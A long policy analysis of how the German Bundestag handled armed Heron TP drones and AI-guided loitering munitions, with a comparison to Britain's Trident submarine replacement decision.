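Lambrecht's complaint that politicians had dragged the matter out is fair only if the extra years of debate added little. They could have had deliberative value, meaning that further discussion improved the decision or made the public more willing to accept it. Any such benefit must be weighed against whatever the Bundeswehr went without while it waited.

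### How members came to accept armed drones

The fullest study of the debate is Johanna Polle's doctoral dissertation at the University of Hamburg. *To Procure or Not to Procure* (2026) asks how the use of armed drones became a political option in the Bundestag between 2009 and 2019. Polle analysed well over 500 documents from the parliament's online archive and added an epilogue that runs to the autumn of 2021. She used discourse analysis, which studies how people describe a subject and which choices those descriptions make possible. She traced what members took drone warfare to mean, which policies they proposed and what role they saw for Germany in the world, and related these to conditions outside parliament.

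Polle describes the debate as highly complex, emotional and politicised. She says armed drones still slowly gained acceptance because drone technology came to seem normal, the parties revised their positions, the membership of parliament changed, and the balance between the two sides shifted. She also cites outside trends and events and a lack of new arguments.

That last reason weakens the case that the debate improved the decision. If members had changed their minds because they heard better arguments, new arguments should have played a large part, and Polle found few. Members may still have learned from growing familiar with drones. By 2019 the Bundeswehr had flown the Heron 1 for nine years, so a member who had worried in 2010 about what German officers would do with large drones had some evidence about this. But that evidence came from the flights, and members would have had it without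 any hearings.

Polle's finding has limits. "A lack of new arguments" is a reader's judgement, not a count. Parliamentary documents also show what members said in public better than what party leaders agreed in private, and the main period she studied ends a year before the finance ministry held back the missile submission.

Just after the Bundestag approved the lease in 2018, the military drone specialist Ulrike Franke reported in the Berlin Policy Journal's *Red Herring & Black Swan* that drones had come up 102 times in the Bundestag between 2006 and 2014, in debates, written questions and formal requests for information. Almost half of these were about American drones, chiefly the targeted killings in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. About a quarter concerned American drones stationed or tested on or over German territory. In January 2013 members finally questioned the government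 about its own plans for an armed drone, but they again talked mostly about Pakistan. One liberal member asked, "What does this have to do with our procurement plans, for God's sake?"

German drones got little attention, although the Bundeswehr's small LUNA reconnaissance drone flew more than 6,000 sorties in Afghanistan between 2003 and 2014. Franke thinks the debate left out the questions that mattered for a purchase, such as which conflicts the Bundeswehr should expect and what equipment it would need for them. Her count supports her view of where members' attention went, but it ends in 2014 and doesn't cover the later debate. She saw some improvement by 2018, but called it "too little, too late".

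### The limits and where they came from

The limits that came with the missiles in April 2022 are the best evidence that the delay was real deliberation. *Heron TP in Israel German government arms its drones* (2022), a critical account written the week after the vote, lists the draft's terms. The Bundestag must pass a separate resolution before the drones may fight in any mission area, and that resolution should also specify the limits set by international and constitutional law. Crews must operate the drones only from within the area of operations. The draft also rules out targeted killing, the planned killing of a chosen individual, as a matter of principle.

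Each of these limits removes one part of the American practice that alarmed many Germans in 2012, in which crews far from any battlefield killed selected people in countries where the United States was not openly at war. A minister who called the weapon "ethically neutral" might never have written these limits down if parliament had approved his request at once. By the end of the debate, the SPD and the Greens had also dropped their opposition and voted for the purchase, which makes it harder for a later government to reverse.

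But all three limits had forerunners.

| Limit in the 2022 draft | What already existed |
|---|---|
| No targeted killing | The 2013 coalition agreement rejected "extra-legal killings with drones" |
| Crews in the area of operations | The Bundeswehr had flown all its drones in Afghanistan from inside the country |
| A separate Bundestag resolution for each mission area | The Bundestag already had to authorise every armed deployment abroad |

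The ministry had also published the rules in draft before the vote, and the principles attached to its July 2020 report covered most of what the SPD wanted. The 2022 decision mainly gave the rules more force, because the governing parties tied them to the release of the money. The mandate rule also seems to have become stricter. In 2020 the ministry relied on the authorisation that any armed mission abroad needs, whereas the 2022 draft required the Bundestag to approve the combat use of drones specifically.

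The debate therefore deserves some credit for the limits, mostly for the years before July 2020. The ban on targeted killing goes back to the part of the debate that Franke considered a distraction. Members who kept asking about Pakistan got both governing parties to promise in 2013 that Germany would not copy the practice.

Opponents of the weapons also criticised the quality of the discussion. According to *Heron TP in Israel German government arms its drones*, mainly advocates attended the ministry's 2020 events. The advocates argued that armed drones could patrol over camps and escort convoys, and critics answered that nobody had shown a need for this. The same account reports that the ministry, in the Düsseldorf court case over the contract, had praised the Heron TP as precise enough for use in urban areas. Critics feared that commanders who believed this would fire more often, and in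 more crowded places. The three limits cover who authorises the drones, where the crews sit and which kind of killing is ruled out, but not how often a commander may fire or how near to civilians.

### Why supporters called it obstruction

Those who wanted the missiles thought the SPD already had its answers and was stalling. Dempsey (2021) made this argument in *Why Germany's Soldiers Are Denied Armed Drones*, a few weeks after the SPD stopped the purchase. She noted that the party had started the same dispute before the 2013 election. It was doing badly in the polls, Chancellor Angela Merkel's standing was at a record high, and the SPD's leaders feared losing voters to the Left Party, which firmly opposed armed drones. Claudia Major, a security expert at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, rejected Walter-Borjans's claim that parliament had not debated enough. Polle's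 independent finding about new arguments also supports this view.

Dempsey also quotes Roderich Kiesewetter, a prominent Christian Democrat on the foreign affairs committee. He proposed that crews control the drones from the area of operations and use them only to protect troops against armed attack. "It would be that simple," he said. He made this proposal publicly more than a year before the committees approved the missiles. The budget committee could have written both limits into a conditional resolution in December 2020, as it had done with the lease in 2018. Walter-Borjans and Mützenich asked for more discussion instead, which is the strongest sign that a lack of limits was not their reason for holding back.

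Dempsey calls the refusal a play for votes, but adds that the SPD's leadership really was moving left, citing its opposition to NATO's target of spending 2 percent of national income on defence. Some of those who refused may have wanted votes, and others may have acted on conviction.

### Testing the claim of harm

Kramp-Karrenbauer made the most serious charge against the delay when she said, "We are negligently putting soldiers' lives at risk." Almost 3,200 German soldiers were serving abroad at the time. The charge evokes a drone crew that watches on a screen as attackers fire on a patrol but cannot stop them.

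Dempsey writes that 54 German soldiers had been killed in Afghanistan since 2003, and she mentions a suicide bombing in Kunduz that killed three in 2007. She names no attack that an armed drone would have stopped, and drone crews can rarely identify a suicide bomber in time to strike. Unarmed drones can also help in a fight. The Heron TP carries a laser marker, so its crew can mark targets for allied fighter jets or artillery within reach.

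Critics of the purchase replied that no German soldier had been killed by hostile action since 2014. If they are right, the SPD's delay caused none of the deaths in Dempsey's figure. The party could not block the purchase until it joined the government in December 2013, and nobody could have chosen, bought and fitted an armed drone within the following year.

The reply is weaker as proof that soldiers were safe. If fatal attacks come at random and at a steady rate, seven full years without one, from 2015 to 2021, are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate of up to three divided by seven, or about 0.43 a year. At that rate, the postponement of December 2020, which lasted 16 months, would bring slightly more than half a fatal attack on average, and an armed drone would have prevented only some such attacks. This is a rough upper limit, and it leaves out the wounded,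 allied troops and local people, for whom neither side offered figures.

Where soldiers were serving also limits the harm the last postponement could have done. On the ministry's timetable, missiles approved in December 2020 would have reached initial readiness in December 2021 at the earliest, after the Bundeswehr had left Afghanistan. German troops stayed in Mali until December 2023, but the first deployment of the Heron TP to any mission area needed a year of preparation. The postponement could therefore have deprived soldiers of at most a year or so of armed cover in one country. That may have mattered to the troops there, but campaigners on both sides spoke as if far more was at stake.

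### Which delays were parliament's

Parliament and the coalition caused only part of the ten-year wait.

| Period | What held up an armed drone | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to June 2017 | The choice of an aircraft, then a losing bidder's court challenge | Mostly the ministry and the courts |
| June 2017 to June 2018 | The lease left the agenda; an election and coalition talks followed | The coalition parties |
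| June 2018 to December 2020 | The drones had not arrived, and the ministry was slow to begin the promised assessment | Mostly the ministry |
| December 2020 to April 2022 | The finance ministry held back the submission; an election followed | The SPD's leaders |
| April 2022 to November 2026 | Buying and fitting the weapons, and war in Israel | The ministry and its suppliers |

The SPD's two postponements add up to about 28 months, but not all of that time was lost. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the Bundeswehr was supposed to have the Heron TPs from 2018 and that the protest by General Atomics was part of the reason it did not. After the parties agreed on the lease, the five drones were not due until 2021. The missiles could not be used without the drones, and when the committees approved the missiles in 2022, delivery was expected to take two years. A decision on weapons in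 2019 would therefore have been early enough. Until then the argument over missiles caused almost no delay, although the year lost on the lease pushed back the aircraft.

The postponement of December 2020 may have delayed Germany's armed drones by more than the 16 months it took to get approval. Delivery was to take two years, so approval that December would have meant delivery by December 2022. Approval came in April 2022 instead, which moved delivery to April 2024. In October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, where the Bundeswehr was training its crews, and the training stopped. Wall reports in *Luftwaffe Sees Delay In Introducing Armed Heron TP* that the German air force blames the military situation in Israel for its delay in fielding armed drones. An earlier start might have avoided this, but that is a guess, because the programme ran late at several stages and earlier missiles might have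 met some other obstacle. Nobody in the SPD could have foreseen the war, but postponing the project left more time for something to go wrong.

The ministry had accepted part of that risk for speed. The Heron TP had no permit for German airspace, and training flights in Germany would have meant a lot of paperwork, so the Bundeswehr based the drones in Israel. Janes gives a similar reason for leasing them, which avoided licences that could have delayed their entry into service. After the Hamas attack, this arrangement became a bottleneck. Shephard Media's *Germany green-lights Israel’s use of Heron TP combat UAV on Hamas* reports that Germany let Israel use two of the drones against Hamas within days of the attack. The German limits on crews and mandates applied to the Bundeswehr but not to Israeli forces.

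In November 2023 the procurement office changed the operating contract so that the drones could also fly in Germany, according to the Bundeswehr's *German Heron TP kommt nach Deutschland* (2023). They first flew there in May 2024.

The debate may also have drawn attention away from small drones, though this cost is harder to measure. Fabian Hinz, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought Germany had been slow to respond to the development of drones, according to heise online's *Heron TP drone*, and he welcomed the Heron TP's flights as an important step. But he also said that small, commercially available drones were being used on a massive scale in the war in Ukraine, and that the Bundeswehr and most other armies were poorly prepared for them. German politicians had spent a decade debating five large aircraft. It is doubtful that they would otherwise have spent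 it preparing for small ones, since few armies did.

### The weapons decision of November 2026

The April 2022 approval did not put missiles on the drones. Defense Magazine's *Killing with a joystick is bad* (2024) described them as still unarmed in July 2024 and blamed political fighting, but it mistakes the 140 missiles for 140 drones, so the air force's own explanation deserves more weight. In September 2025 the government was still writing of the munition "intended" for the Heron TP. *Germany funds seven defence projects* (Fiorenza) reports that the budget committee approved more Heron TPs that month. When the drone flew at the Berlin air show in June 2026, *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026) described it as an aircraft for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

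When the budget committee approved weapons for the German Heron TP drone on 4 November 2026, the agenda almost certainly listed them under the code name "PAYLOAD 1". CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026), a preview published that morning, lists one of the committee's seven €25 million submissions as a supplementary purchase of "PAYLOAD 1" and adds that nothing more was known about it. The committee dropped the submission for SPIKE-ER2 helicopter missiles at short notice and approved the other six, together worth nearly €1.5 billion according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026). The next day CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) identified one of the six as a supplementary purchase to arm the Heron TP, which had not been public at first. Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5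 Billion* (2026) also lists Heron TP weapons among them. The other five approvals match other items on the agenda, which leaves only "PAYLOAD 1" to match the drone's weapons.

The details of the committee's purchase remain secret. CPM Defence Network reports that the money comes from the regular defence budget but gives no price, quantity or type of weapon. The word "supplementary" suggests an addition to the missiles of 2022. The outlet presents the vote as the approval to arm the drones, although the committees had given that approval four and a half years earlier. According to its photo caption, the drone should from now on also be usable with weapons, which implies that until then it was not. This suggests the drones were still unarmed on the day of the vote, which approved funding but did not itself arm them. DefenseMirror's *Germany Clears New Assault Rifles, F-35 Missiles, Drones,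 Heavy Transport Procurement* does refer to "armed Heron TP drones", but in a passage about flight hours under the lease, and probably means drones that can carry weapons.

The ministry's stated purpose for the drones had also changed, from protecting soldiers on missions abroad to "credibly" carrying out its tasks in deterrence and the defence of the alliance. The 2022 limits rest on a Bundestag mandate for each mission area, which suits a deployment like the one in Mali. Members did not spend their ten years of debate on how such drones should be used in a war with Russia.

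They also know less about the weapon than the long public debate would suggest. In 2025 the Left Party asked which munition the Heron TP would carry and who would supply it. The Bundestag's *Rüstungsimporte aus Israel* (2025) records that the government refused to answer, even in classified form. The government argued that an enemy who knew the type could prepare countermeasures, and that it had promised the producing country complete secrecy. It also called such a detailed question "administrative over-control" that went beyond parliament's proper supervision of the executive. The risk of countermeasures is a serious reason for secrecy. But the ministry had argued for this drone partly because its weapon could have a small explosive charge, and members of the Bundestag cannot check that claim by asking which weapon the government bought.

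The drone lease runs for nine years, with an option to extend it by up to three more, according to Shephard Media. If the nine years began when the two defence ministries signed their agreement in June 2018, the basic term ends in mid-2027, about seven months after the committee approved the additional weapons. The Left Party also asked in 2025 whether Germany would buy the drones when the lease ended, and the government classified its answer.

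## Germany's AI-guided attack drones and approval in stages, 2026

On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved several thousand attack drones, the first purpose-built ones for the Bundeswehr, which had bought its first samples for testing less than eleven months earlier. Christian Democrats and Social Democrats were governing together again, having previously failed for eight years to agree on missiles for five leased aircraft.

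The weapons are loitering munitions, one-way attack drones that circle over an area and then dive on a target. Helsing, a Munich start-up, makes the HX-2, and Stark Defence, a Berlin start-up, makes the Virtus. Each company got a first order of €268 million, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the quantities at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus, or about €62,000 and €122,000 apiece, less if the money also covers ground equipment. The drones will go first to the armoured brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania to deter Russia. The committee had itself pushed for this in 2025, when it "ordered" what Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehrs 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions* took to be strike drones for the brigade.

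### Where the operator decides

An operator sends the drone to a general area, where it circles. Its onboard software analyses the sensor data and proposes possible targets to the operator, who is a safe distance away. If the operator clears the attack, the drone locks on to the target and steers itself into it.

These drones don't count as autonomous weapons as long as the operator has to approve each attack. They also meet the SPD's July 2020 condition, which ruled out fully automated weapons. But the SPD set that condition during an argument about the Heron TP, a remotely piloted aircraft, so members had little reason to ask what an operator can still check once software has picked the target, how long the operator has to check it, or how many drones one person may supervise.

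The operator's decision also depends on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front in Ukraine had cut HX-2s off from their operators, according to IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group. Bloomberg also reported that these drones lacked the AI components that should have let them fly without a pilot. A drone that loses its link after clearance may still hit its target, because it steers itself for the last stretch. If the link fails before clearance, the drone is wasted. Armies that use such drones will be tempted to let the software attack without the operator's clearance.

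### A first stage and a retained veto

The defence ministry had asked for much more room to spend. It planned seven-year framework contracts with ceilings of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to the trade site DroneXL. A framework contract sets the terms for later orders without obliging the buyer to place them, and the first orders came to only an eighth of the combined ceilings. The ministry's plan was therefore already staged, and the committee changed who decides on the later stages.

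It did this with a conditional resolution, as it had for the Heron TP lease in 2018. The resolution released the money for the first orders and cut both ceilings to €1 billion. The ministry must report on the purchases and needs a new vote for anything above the ceiling. Members warned that a lack of parliamentary control risked "billions in de facto budget commitments". The worry makes sense even though a framework doesn't oblige anyone to buy, because an army that has trained its crews on one drone and built units around it doesn't easily switch to another.

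Under the ministry's plan, members who lost confidence in the Virtus in 2028 would have needed a majority to stop further orders. Under the resolution, the ministry needs a majority to go past €1 billion, and without one the orders end there. A member who still doubts that the drones work can therefore vote for the first stage. By the second vote, the Bundeswehr should have fired the drones with live warheads and trained with them in Lithuania, which it could not do before it owned any.

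The committee will still rely on reports from the ministry that wants the drones. The finance ministry will decide when the next submission reaches the committee for a vote, as it did in December 2020.

The committee's veto may also apply only once orders exceed €1 billion, enough for about 16,000 HX-2s at the first order's prices, or nearly four times the first batch. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that only orders above that ceiling need renewed approval, while Großwald describes a new vote at each call-off (an order under a framework). The committee's agenda for that day, Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026), partly supports Großwald's account, since it lists a first call-off of thermal imagers from an existing framework as a separate €25 million submission.

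### What the committee knew about the drones

In trials in October 2025, all 17 test flights of the HX-2 succeeded, while the Virtus failed to hit a target in four attempts with British and German forces. DroneXL, which reports both results, finds it odd that the two drones' makers still got identical contracts.

But a drone can fly successfully without hitting its target, and four attempts are very few. A drone that hits half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of missing all four. According to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which IMI quotes, the drones in the German tests also flew without live warheads, and the Bundeswehr was partly using the tests to assess the software and brief future operators.

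The HX-2's record in Ukraine was disputed. The newspaper Die Welt reported that one Ukrainian unit scored hits or near hits in about 40 percent of its missions. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or defects, and about 15 percent were lost to enemy fire or target-tracking faults. A briefing from Kyiv gave a hit rate of 36 percent and cited Russian jamming as the cause. Helsing denied this, called the early results encouraging and said it was too soon to draw conclusions. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had held off on further orders.

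A 36 percent hit rate is higher than the Bundeswehr's assumption. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reported in September that the Bundeswehr apparently expects a rate of at least 25 percent under combat conditions. At 25 percent, a unit needs about eight drones for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. Each hit takes four HX-2s on average, which together cost roughly €250,000, far less than a tank. Whether the weapon is worth buying depends on price and quantity as much as on accuracy, and a budget committee is well placed to judge that.

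Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defence budget for the SPD on the committee, defended the identical contracts to Defense News: "We want to treat everybody equally." He argued that with several manufacturers available, the ministry and parliament could later direct money to the best product. To save time, the Bundeswehr was letting soldiers test the drones and train on them at the same time, which usually makes buying new technology riskier, so the contracts let the government withdraw if a manufacturer fails the qualification tests.

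### The dispute over Peter Thiel

Much of the public argument before the vote was about one of Stark's investors, Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. He has drawn criticism in Germany for remarks hostile to liberal democracy. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of parliament, complained that the government could not explain how much influence Thiel had at Stark. Her colleague Sebastian Schäfer, one of the five members who reported to the committee on the contracts, suggested that the company find another investor.

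The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, had also asked for clarity a week earlier. Stark answered that Thiel held less than 10 percent, with no special access to technical details and no insight into operational decisions. Pistorius told reporters that the company had confirmed this in writing and that there were "absolutely no concerns", according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). The ministry's report to members was confidential, so outsiders must rely on statements from Stark and the minister.

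It's unclear whether the dispute affected the resolution. Großwald thinks the cap was partly a response to it. The cap cut Stark's potential contract by 65 percent and Helsing's by only 32 percent. But it also fits Schwarz's wish for equal treatment, and according to a Reuters report cited by DroneXL, the members' proposal did not refer to Thiel.

### From the vote to the live-warhead tests

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest defence company, had missed the first round because it could not show a working demonstrator in time. At the end of March the ministry asked the committee for a third framework, worth about €300 million at first and €2.4 billion in all. Tassev (2026), in *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall*, cites a Der Spiegel report that committee members did not know prices or quantities a week before the expected vote, although Reuters was already quoting sums from a finance ministry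 paper. Der Spiegel also reported that Pistorius had dropped the usual development and testing cycles because time was short.

Rheinmetall signed a smaller framework. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026) records a first order of €300 million within a ceiling of €1 billion. The three ceilings total €3 billion, a third of the roughly €9 billion that Schwarz expects the whole attack drone programme to cost.

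The Virtus passed its live-warhead tests at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The drones had to hit their targets reliably, and their warheads had to detonate properly. The Bundeswehr's announcement, published in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), doesn't include the number of shots or hits. The overall qualification was still running.

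The Virtus missed on all four attempts in October 2025, but it passed more than two months before its rival. If the committee had picked a single winner in February based on the earlier trials, it would probably have dropped the Virtus.

Approval in stages has not visibly slowed the programme so far. In February Großwald put the first deliveries in early 2027, and in November the Bundeswehr said it expected them before the end of 2026. The Lithuania brigade is to receive the drones from 2027. DroneXL reports that the army wants one drone battery of 60 to 150 soldiers ready that year and five more units by 2029.

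The committee has not yet had a chance to use its veto. CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt 4 Rüstungsvorhaben* (2026) lists the four submissions it approved on 14 October, none of them for loitering munitions. None of the six it approved on 4 November was for loitering munitions either, though one covered weapons for the Heron TP, worth more than €250 million by Großwald's account. On 7 November, Großwald still listed the next loitering munition order as a future step.

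The war in Ukraine shows how fast these weapons can lose their value. Russia's Lancet and Molniya drones were long among its most effective tactical weapons there. But hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that, according to the Ukrainian general staff, Ukrainian forces stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 that Russia sent between 29 October and 4 November 2026, almost 91 percent. Ukraine has an interest in reporting a high figure, and Russian defences may do worse or better against German drones. Still, a government that had spent €4.3 billion on two models would have much more to lose from such a change than one that had spent €536 million.

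### The committee's workload and the €25 million rule

The two drone contracts were items 10 and 11 of 25 on an agenda that the committee's secretariat issued six days before the sitting. One of the two submissions was classified for official use only. The agenda also covered former chancellor Gerhard Schröder's office, energy costs in nursing homes and student grants. The same five members, one from each parliamentary group, reported on all eight defence items, including the drone contracts.

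The Bundestag budget committee decided on 97 military submissions in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Those in 2025 were worth more than €83.5 billion. Defence Industry Europe's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* reports that members once approved about €50 billion for 30 projects together. By 4 November 2026 they had decided on another 68 submissions, with 38 more planned before the end of the year.

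The members used their power over prices, suppliers and delivery dates to delay orders or set conditions on them. In April 2026 they paused an order for tank containers because the price per unit had risen by 105 percent. In July they approved four frigates for €6.3 billion but demanded quarterly reports, cost control and a fixed date for the first ship.

Many in the government and the procurement office would like the budget committee to see fewer contracts. Annette Lehnigk-Emden, who heads the procurement office, reopened the argument about the €25 million threshold in August 2025, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). The coalition agreement had already proposed raising it. On 23 September 2026, the budget committee approved twelve submissions in one sitting. That day Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, proposed abolishing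 the submissions and giving parliament a body to supervise defence planning in exchange.

Other reforms change how the ministry buys, but not parliament's approval of purchases. In July 2025 the cabinet raised the value limits in the tendering rules for Bundeswehr contracts, according to a Bundestag committee report. A government bill to speed up military planning and procurement came before the budget committee in January 2026 (Bundestag, *1. Ergänzungsmitteilung*, 2026).

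Each first order for the attack drones was worth €268 million, so a higher threshold would have made no difference to them unless it rose more than tenfold. Raising it would free members from smaller contracts and might give them more time for the large ones. Abolition would do more harm, because members need a submission to attach conditions to. Röwekamp's alternative has one advantage for AI weapons, which is that a planning body could consider how much of an attack a machine should carry out before anyone drafts a contract. The body would need the power to stop a project for its conclusions to have any effect.

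### The complaint of too little debate

Just before the vote, Tobias Pflüger wrote for IMI that the purchase was an epochal break and was drawing hardly any political debate, the opposite of the criticism the SPD's leaders had faced in 2020. Instead, people were arguing in public about whether the drones worked. He also complained that the government was buying them without ethical criteria for their use, which had been central to the argument over the Heron TP.

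Pflüger opposes the purchase and so had an interest in a longer debate, but that doesn't make him wrong. News reports of the February resolution describe a ceiling, reporting duties and a new vote. None mentions a condition on how long an operator must have to check a target, what the drone may do after losing its link, or which targets the software may propose. The Bundestag's 2022 limits for the Heron TP don't fill this gap, because members wrote them for missions abroad, not for a brigade whose task is to stop a Russian attack.

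It is fair to reply that Germans had already spent ten years arguing about armed drones. AFP attributes the change of mood to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the heavy use of drones there, and Schwarz gave the same explanation. For Germans who worried mainly about secret killings in countries at peace, drones that defend Lithuania against tanks raise fewer problems than the Heron TP did. That reply holds for armed drones in general, but not for target selection by software, which was new and barely discussed in those ten years.

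The budget committee could have dealt with this. A conditional resolution can limit use as well as spending, as the 2022 draft did. But the committee mostly looks at spending, and the measures it has asked for may create an awkward incentive to reduce the operator's role. If the ministry reports hit rates, and jamming of the operator's link is a main cause of misses, a drone that relies less on its operator will score better and get the next order.

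A new vote also depends on the amount of money involved. The contracts contain innovation clauses that require the manufacturers to supply up-to-date technology, so the software will keep changing for seven years. An update that let the drone attack after losing its link might cost very little, and the ministry could install it without reaching the €1 billion ceiling or even the €25 million threshold. To catch such an update, the committee would have to require the ministry to come back to it before any version of the HX-2 or the Virtus could attack without a person's clearance, whatever the update cost.

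## Britain's nuclear submarines and a postponement with an end date, 2007 to 2016

Britain's government also postponed a large defence purchase while its junior coalition partner wanted more study. But it set a year for the decision and kept designing the submarines in the meantime, and the House of Commons voted that year.

Four Vanguard-class submarines carry Britain's nuclear weapons on Trident ballistic missiles. The Royal Navy has kept up nuclear patrols without a break since 1969, a practice called continuous at-sea deterrence. In 2006 a Labour government proposed a new class of submarines to carry the same missiles. The Commons accepted the principle in March 2007, though the Liberal Democrats voted against it. Design studies began that month, according to the builders' timeline, Dreadnought Alliance's *Progress*.

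In May 2010 the Liberal Democrats, whose manifesto had promised to "rule out the like-for-like replacement" of Trident, entered a coalition with the Conservatives, who wanted the new submarines. The coalition agreement committed the government to keeping a nuclear deterrent but left the Liberal Democrats free to "continue to make the case for alternatives". Labour still supported replacement, so the Conservatives could have found a majority without their partner, as Germany's Christian Democrats could have for armed drones. In both countries the junior party was a veto player because it was in the coalition, rather than because of its number of seats.

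### The date and the study

Prime Minister David Cameron announced on 19 October 2010 that the navy would keep the Vanguards in service longer. The navy would need the first new submarine in 2028 instead of 2024, and the final investment decision, known as main gate, could wait until around 2016. The next election had to take place by May 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK Postpones Trident Replacement Amid Cuts*.

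On 18 May 2011 the defence secretary, Liam Fox, told the Commons that the government had approved the detailed design phase, which would cost about £3 billion up to 2016. In the same statement he announced an official study of alternatives, "to assist the Liberal Democrats in making the case" for them. He thought the study would very likely reach "exactly the same conclusion" as the 2006 plan, according to the record of the debate republished on Parallel Parliament (2011).

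Civil servants in the Cabinet Office ran the study, and two Liberal Democrat ministers supervised it, first Nick Harvey and from late 2012 Danny Alexander. *Reading the findings of the UK Trident Alternatives Review* (Ingram, 2013) gives the planned length as 18 months. The study took 26, but the government still published the result three years before the main decision. Although Fox had said that most of the report would stay secret, the government released an unclassified version that contains the reasoning and cost comparisons and leaves out some details.

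### What the review asked and found

The Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) examined whether Britain could have a credible nuclear deterrent without submarines, whether it could use submarines differently, for instance by putting nuclear cruise missiles on its attack submarines, and whether it could still deter an attack without patrolling continuously. Officials had to assess the options without recommending one.

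They began with a long list and removed whatever was too risky, too expensive or impossible to field by about 2035. They excluded drones because of concerns about keeping political control over them and about the legality of unmanned nuclear weapons. They then costed four ways of replacing Trident with cruise missiles, which fly to the target within the atmosphere and have a shorter range:

- six large aircraft
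- 36 F-35 fighter jets
- five attack submarines
- three attack submarines, plus two Trident submarines converted to fire cruise missiles

They compared these with a fleet of three or four new Trident submarines.

All four cruise missile options would have cost more than either Trident fleet, mainly because of the warhead. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratories specialise in the Trident warhead, and the officials estimated that a cruise missile warhead would take 24 years to develop and cost £8 billion to £10 billion, compared with £4 billion for a new Trident warhead. Work starting in 2016 would finish around 2040. The navy could not safely run the Vanguards that long, even after extending their lives from 25 years to 37, so Britain would have to build two new Trident submarines to cover the gap. Without those two, the aircraft would have cost less over their lifetime than the Trident submarines.

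The postponement weakened an already poor case for the cruise missile, because the officials counted the 24 years from 2016, the new decision date. A warhead begun in 2011 would have been ready in about 2035, when the youngest Vanguard would be about 36 years old. That is barely inside the limit, and a single old submarine cannot patrol continuously, so the earlier start might not have saved the cruise missile.

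The officials gave a less definite answer to the third question. They described several ways to patrol less, from regular patrols that might be far from any target to keeping the submarines in port and deploying them only if the threat grew. They judged that these could work if the government was confident it would see a crisis coming, but none offered the same resilience as continuous patrols. Alexander told the Commons that ending continuous patrols and buying three submarines instead of four would save about £4 billion over the life of the system.

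The officials did not examine whether Britain should have nuclear weapons at all. A critique in openDemocracy compared the study to a smoker's review of alternatives to cigars that considers only other things to smoke. Alexander answered that none of the three main parties wanted to disarm unilaterally. That is a fair defence of the question, since the study had to settle a dispute inside a coalition that had already agreed to stay a nuclear power. Bob Ainsworth, a former Labour defence secretary, objected that the officials had taken no evidence from outside government. BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, listed similar gaps in its *Commentary on the UK Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) but credited the review with giving the public more information than ever.

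### Who changed their minds

The Liberal Democrat leadership moved furthest. Opening the Commons debate on 17 July 2013, Alexander accepted that a system based on Trident was the most cost-effective replacement, but he now argued for fewer submarines and an end to continuous patrols. Philip Dunne, a Conservative defence minister who closed the debate for the same government, called this "a major U-turn" (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Alternatives Review*, 2013). He was right about the weapon, because the manifesto, which Alexander wrote, had promised an alternative to Trident, and Alexander had concluded that none would be ready in time.

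Dunne attributed the new position to the Liberal Democrats' wish to keep some difference from the Conservatives and please members who wanted disarmament. He pointed out that newspapers had reported that the party preferred two submarines, although the review had not examined a permanent fleet of two. Alexander would not say in the debate how many submarines his party wanted.

Labour committed itself more firmly when its spokesman Kevan Jones confirmed that the party wanted continuous patrols, most likely with four submarines. Dunne said this had not been Labour's position a week earlier. Jones said the review only reinforced what Labour already thought, so it may have led the party to state its view rather than change it. The Conservatives did not change their position.

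### The vote of July 2016

The Conservatives won the 2015 election outright, and the Liberal Democrats kept eight seats. In November 2015 Michael Fallon, by then defence secretary, said the decision had to be made in 2016 because a nuclear submarine takes over a decade to build and test. He added that design work was "already far advanced", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trident* (2015).

On 18 July 2016 the Commons voted 471 to 116 for a motion to replace the Vanguards with four new submarines and keep up continuous patrols. UK Parliament's *MPs debate the UK's nuclear deterrent* (2016) gives 472 to 117, the result announced in the chamber, but that count includes a Labour member who, according to Forces News, voted on both sides to signal an abstention.

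TheyWorkForYou's *UK's Nuclear Deterrent* (2016), a record of the votes, shows 322 Conservatives in favour and one against, enough to carry the motion even if everyone else who voted had opposed it. Labour split, with 141 in favour and 47 against, including its leader, Jeremy Corbyn. All 52 Scottish National Party members and all seven Liberal Democrats who voted opposed the motion. The Liberal Democrats' vote was consistent with their 2013 position, because the motion specified a fourth submarine and continuous patrols, both of which Alexander had argued against.

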